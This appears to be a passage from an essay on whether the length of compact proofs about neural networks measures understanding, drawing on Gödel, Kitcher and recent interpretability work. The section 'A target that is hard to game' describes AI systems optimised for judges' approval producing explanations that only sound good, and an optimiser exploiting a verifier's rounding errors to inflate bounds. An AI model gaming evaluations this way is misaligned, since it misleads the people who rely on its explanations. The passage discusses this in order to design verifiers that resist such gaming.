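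A natural way to measure the length of a compact proof is to count additions and multiplications, the operations the network performs. Counting in other units, such as operations on single bits, mostly multiplies the length by some factor instead of adding a constant. One multiplication of 32-bit numbers takes thousands of bit operations and one addition takes far fewer, so changing the unit can change which of two proofs is shorter if they use a different mix of the two. This could easily happen with proofs of 2²¹ and 2²² operations, but not with the cubic proof and brute force, which differ by a factor of four million.

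### Stronger axioms

Proof length also depends on which axioms the proof may use. In 1936, the logician Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger system can greatly shorten some proofs. For any function f that a computer can calculate, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ, there are theorems provable in both systems whose shortest proof has length n in the stronger system but is longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

For example, let S be a consistent system for ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

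1. Suppose S had such a proof of G. Then G would be false, and S could establish this by examining the proof. S would prove both G and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do. So there is no such proof, and G is true.
2. S can also prove G, by going through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of G. By step 1, any proof of G in S must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.
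3. Now add the axiom "S is consistent". The argument in step 1 becomes a proof of G in the stronger system, and it takes a few pages.

The new axiom contains no information about any neural network. If adding an axiom like this shortened a proof about a network, the proof would score better even though nobody understood the network any better.

Gross and colleagues require the time needed to check a proof to be proportional to its length. Both systems in the example can meet this requirement, so it doesn't rule out Gödel's effect. To rule it out, one would also have to use the same axioms throughout.

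The practical danger is probably small. Any system strong enough for arithmetic can prove the exact accuracy of the four-number network by brute force in about 2⁴⁷ steps, so changing the axioms can't shorten the proof by more than that. The steps counted in the published proofs are arithmetic on the weights. Stronger axioms could shorten that arithmetic only by making it possible to prove that a faster program is sound, and the existing soundness arguments rely on elementary facts about averages and worst cases. Gödel's result is a more serious problem for the general idea that proof length measures understanding whatever the axioms.

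### The shortest description

*Elegant Lisp Programs* calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program has the same output. No program can determine, for every program, whether it is elegant, so there is no general method for checking that a description is as short as possible.

Suppose there were such a tester. We could then write a program that goes through all programs in order of size, uses the tester to find the first elegant one longer than a million bits, runs that program and prints its output. Our program consists of the tester and a few extra instructions. If it has fewer than a million bits, it is smaller than the "elegant" program but has the same output, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, we can replace a million with a large enough number, which adds only a few digits to our program.

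Producing a short description shows that one exists, but there is no general way to show that nothing shorter exists. The length of the shortest known description is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum length.

In principle, this argument doesn't apply to compact proofs, because a computer could check every candidate shorter than the brute-force proof, each in a limited time, and pick the shortest valid one. But there are about 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates of just two million bits, so the search would never finish. In practice, the length of a known proof is therefore also an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

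The lack of a lower bound on length does no harm when grading a written explanation, because the explanation's length is known. It matters more when ranking the ideas behind two proofs, because someone may later find a much shorter way to use the losing idea. It matters most when judging how much remains to be understood. For the copying table in the largest-number networks, Gross and colleagues would need a lower bound to know that they had nothing left to find.

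### Proofs that convince and proofs that explain

Some proofs establish a theorem without showing why it is true. *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (Kitcher, 1989) discusses two proofs that if a smooth function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between.

The short proof relies on a drawing. One can draw the function's graph without lifting the pencil. The graph starts below the axis and ends above it, so it must cross the axis somewhere.

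Bolzano found this convincing but thought it failed to give the reason for the theorem, and he began a longer proof that Weierstrass later completed. In modern terms, the proof lets s be the smallest number with no points to its right at which the function is negative. If the function were negative at s, it would also be negative slightly to the right, because it can't jump, and this would contradict the definition of s. If it were positive at s, it would also be positive slightly to the left, so s would not be the smallest such number. The function must therefore be zero at s.

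The longer proof works only if the number s exists, and it does because the real line has no gaps. The theorem would fail if we had only fractions. For example, the function x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, but no fraction makes it zero, since √2 isn't a fraction. The longer proof also covers functions that never jump but are too jagged to draw. Kitcher thinks this wider reach makes the proof explanatory.

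Philosophers disagree about whether any proof is explanatory in itself. Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof uses a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and that changing this property shows how the result changes. The number line's lack of gaps fits that description fairly well. Michael Resnik and David Kushner replied in 1987 that Steiner's criteria misclassify some proofs, and that whether a proof explains anything depends on what the reader wants to know.

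A defender of proof length could answer that the pencil argument is short only because it skips the essential step. A strict checker would reject it, and completing it would mean adding the fact about gaps. This answer is harder to give for another of Kitcher's examples. A few clever substitutions are enough to derive the long-known formula for solving cubic equations, such as x³ + 2x = 5. Lagrange felt that such derivations don't show why a formula exists. Galois later supplied a general theory that does, but it is much longer than the substitutions.

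For this one formula, the less explanatory proof is shorter. A unificationist would reply that we should add up the length over everything the theory proves, since Galois's theory covers equations of every degree. Compact proofs favour general theory even more, because their length excludes the soundness argument entirely. A long theory that reduces the work on each network therefore makes the measured proof shorter. But the length then omits what may be the hardest part for a person to follow.

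A proof could also be short and rigorous but use concepts that no person has. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* discusses a conjecture, the weak principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. If the conjecture is true, the patterns that shorten an explanation will usually be ones that people can learn to recognise. Nobody has proved it, and the paper's theorems do not depend on it. The paper also mentions "epiplexity", a proposed measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power could extract, which should come closer to measuring what a person can use.

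### Prediction without causes

A compressed record can be accurate without showing what causes what. The rule "when the barometer falls, a storm follows" compresses years of weather records into one line, but holding up the barometer's needle would not prevent a storm.

Length also doesn't show which facts explain which. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. One can just as easily calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that this problem is fatal to Kitcher's theory and that unifying power alone can't determine which arguments are explanatory.

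Kitcher had pointed out that the same asymmetry occurs in mathematics, where there are no causes. The usual rules for a group are that one element changes nothing and that every element has an inverse. They imply that division never has more than one answer. For finite groups, the rules can also be derived from this fact about division, but mathematicians regard only the first derivation as explanatory. Kitcher argues that the explanatory derivation is the one that generalises, and only the first also works for infinite sets. With the positive whole numbers under addition, for example, subtraction never has more than one answer, but no positive number undoes the addition of another.

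Kitcher adds that a full list of causes is not always the best explanation. In his example, the ratio of boys to girls at birth in one city stays close to 1.04 to 1 for a century. The complete causal history would include every conception and pregnancy. A better explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers at the age of reproduction, and more boys than girls die before then. Salmon (1990) thought that the causal and unification traditions could largely be reconciled after decades of conflict.

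The causes of a neural network's behaviour matter because people want to change that behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* counts support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, since knowing which parts produce a behaviour makes it clearer how to control it. Compact proofs offer some of this support because their soundness argument covers every network of the same design. After editing the weights, one can rerun the same program and get a guarantee for the edited network. But the guarantee is only a lower bound on performance, so a drop from 95% to 40% could mean that the network performs worse or only that the bound has become looser.

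The steps of a proof also don't have to match anything that happens in the network. The sub-cubic proofs test a hypothetical number, never found in any input, that receives as much attention as one number and harms the output as much as another. An experiment that overwrites part of the network shows what depends on that part but, unlike a proof, guarantees nothing about untested inputs. A researcher who wants to alter a network safely would have good reason to use both methods.

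### Simplicity as one virtue among several

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (May 2025), draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation. It defines a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. As an example, it applies the framework to the trace of a network's computation, which is essentially Gross's "I ran the model".

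| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | Follows the steps from cause to effect | Yes |
| Accuracy | Makes the observed data probable | Yes |
| Precision | Makes narrow, risky predictions | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail | Yes |
| Co-explanation | Accounts for observations together, not one by one | No |
| Simplicity | Is short or has few parts | No |
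| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that weren't available earlier | No |
| Hard to vary | Gets worse if one changes any part | No |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | No |

Most of these have a mathematical definition. Co-explanation, for instance, is the logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to all the data together, minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each observation alone. Suppose two switches are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. An explanation that treats the switches separately gives a probability of ¼ that both are on, while one that includes the link gives ½. When both are on, the first explanation therefore has a co-explanation of zero bits and the second has one bit.

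Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is a measure of its complexity. If k(E) is a length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the total of the two-part code with a minus sign. Length therefore influences more of the framework than the single entry for simplicity suggests.

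In "Evaluating Explanations", Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly. They argue that the method directly optimises accuracy and simplicity, that more precise explanations give tighter bounds, and that a useful bound generally requires a causal-mechanistic explanation. They describe producing informative proofs about much larger models as an open problem, and regard such proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations. Jaburi has a stake in the method, since he co-wrote the work that applied compact proofs to rival explanations of how networks compute group operations.

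The rating for simplicity is also somewhat uncertain. The framework has three measures of simplicity: the number of assumptions in an explanation, its length in bits, and the size of the smallest program that generates it. Compact proofs use a fourth, the time it takes to check the proof. A very small program can run for years, so an explanation can be simple by the framework's measures and still have a very long proof.

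The framework is more useful for identifying what a score leaves out than for choosing between methods. It provides no weights for the virtues and allows that researchers with different goals may value them differently. It also grades methods on three levels, from "not virtuous" to "highly virtuous", using criteria that careful people could easily disagree about, such as whether a method "makes limited effort" to avoid arbitrary explanations.

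### A target that is hard to game

Disagreement between human judges becomes a bigger problem if AI systems produce the explanations. An AI system optimised for the judges' approval may learn to write explanations that only sound good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gross told Filan he wanted a target that a powerful optimiser couldn't cheat on. He gave the example of an early OpenAI project that used one GPT model to label the neurons of another. He liked the work but found it hard to say how much to trust the labels. If a system instead returns a proof of the network's performance, people can grade it by its length and the tightness of its bound, without judging whether it sounds convincing.

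This is the best argument for a single numerical score, and it depends on soundness. A sound verifier never returns a bound above the true accuracy, however persuasive or misleading the explanation is. To stay sound against an optimiser, the verifier would also have to account for rounding, which the published bounds do not. Otherwise, the optimiser could search for inputs that make the verifier's rounding errors add up to a higher bound.

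A sound proof can't give a false guarantee, but it can still be useless as an explanation. For example, storing the four-number network's tables makes the brute-force check far shorter but requires no knowledge of what the network learned. An automated search would probably find many such shortcuts before it found anything that interests people. It might also leave out facts that people care about but that don't shorten the proof, such as the steady rise of the same network's scale of size.

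Fruitfulness can also be quantified, using data that nobody had when the explanation was written. One could combine the two approaches by using proofs to reject explanations that don't hold up, then testing how well people can use the remaining ones to predict the network's behavior in new situations.

### Three claims about length

How strong the objections are depends on what one claims for proof length. The most modest claim is that it ranks explanations of one fact about one network. This requires proofs of the same kind of statement, under the same axioms and with steps counted the same way. The proofs also need either equal bounds or equal lengths, so that only one number differs. The gap has to be too large to come from the choice of units, and people should have put similar effort into turning each explanation into a proof. The comparison of explanations for group operations met most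 of these conditions, although the same researchers wrote both verifiers and had proposed one of the explanations.

A more ambitious claim is that proof length can rank networks by how well people understand them. This requires a common scale, and the obvious candidates fail. Raw length makes the networks for sequences of twenty numbers look less well understood than those for four, although the cubic proof uses the same insight for both. Dividing by the length of the brute-force proof makes the networks for twenty look better understood, because the cubic proof is shorter than brute force by a factor of 2¹¹⁹ for twenty numbers and 2²² for four. Gross's preferred measure, the growth rate, correctly treats the two cases alike. But it doesn't distinguish between a network whose proof is long because people understand it poorly and one whose proof is long because no short proof exists. Distinguishing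 them would require lower bounds on proof length, which are usually much harder to obtain than short proofs.

The most ambitious claim is that understanding a network is just having a short proof about it. If so, any gain in understanding would shorten the proof or tighten its bound, and any shorter proof or tighter bound would be a gain in understanding. The scale of size is a counterexample to the first implication, and the stored tables are a counterexample to the second. Wilkenfeld's account can handle both cases because, unlike proof length, it includes the person who understands and the information that is useful to them.

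The strongest claim, that understanding a network is just a matter of having a shorter proof about it, needs evidence about people as well as proofs. Researchers could teach one group the shortest known proof about a network and another group a longer explanation in ordinary terms, then ask both to predict the effects of editing the weights. If the group with the longer explanation did better, the claim would be false.
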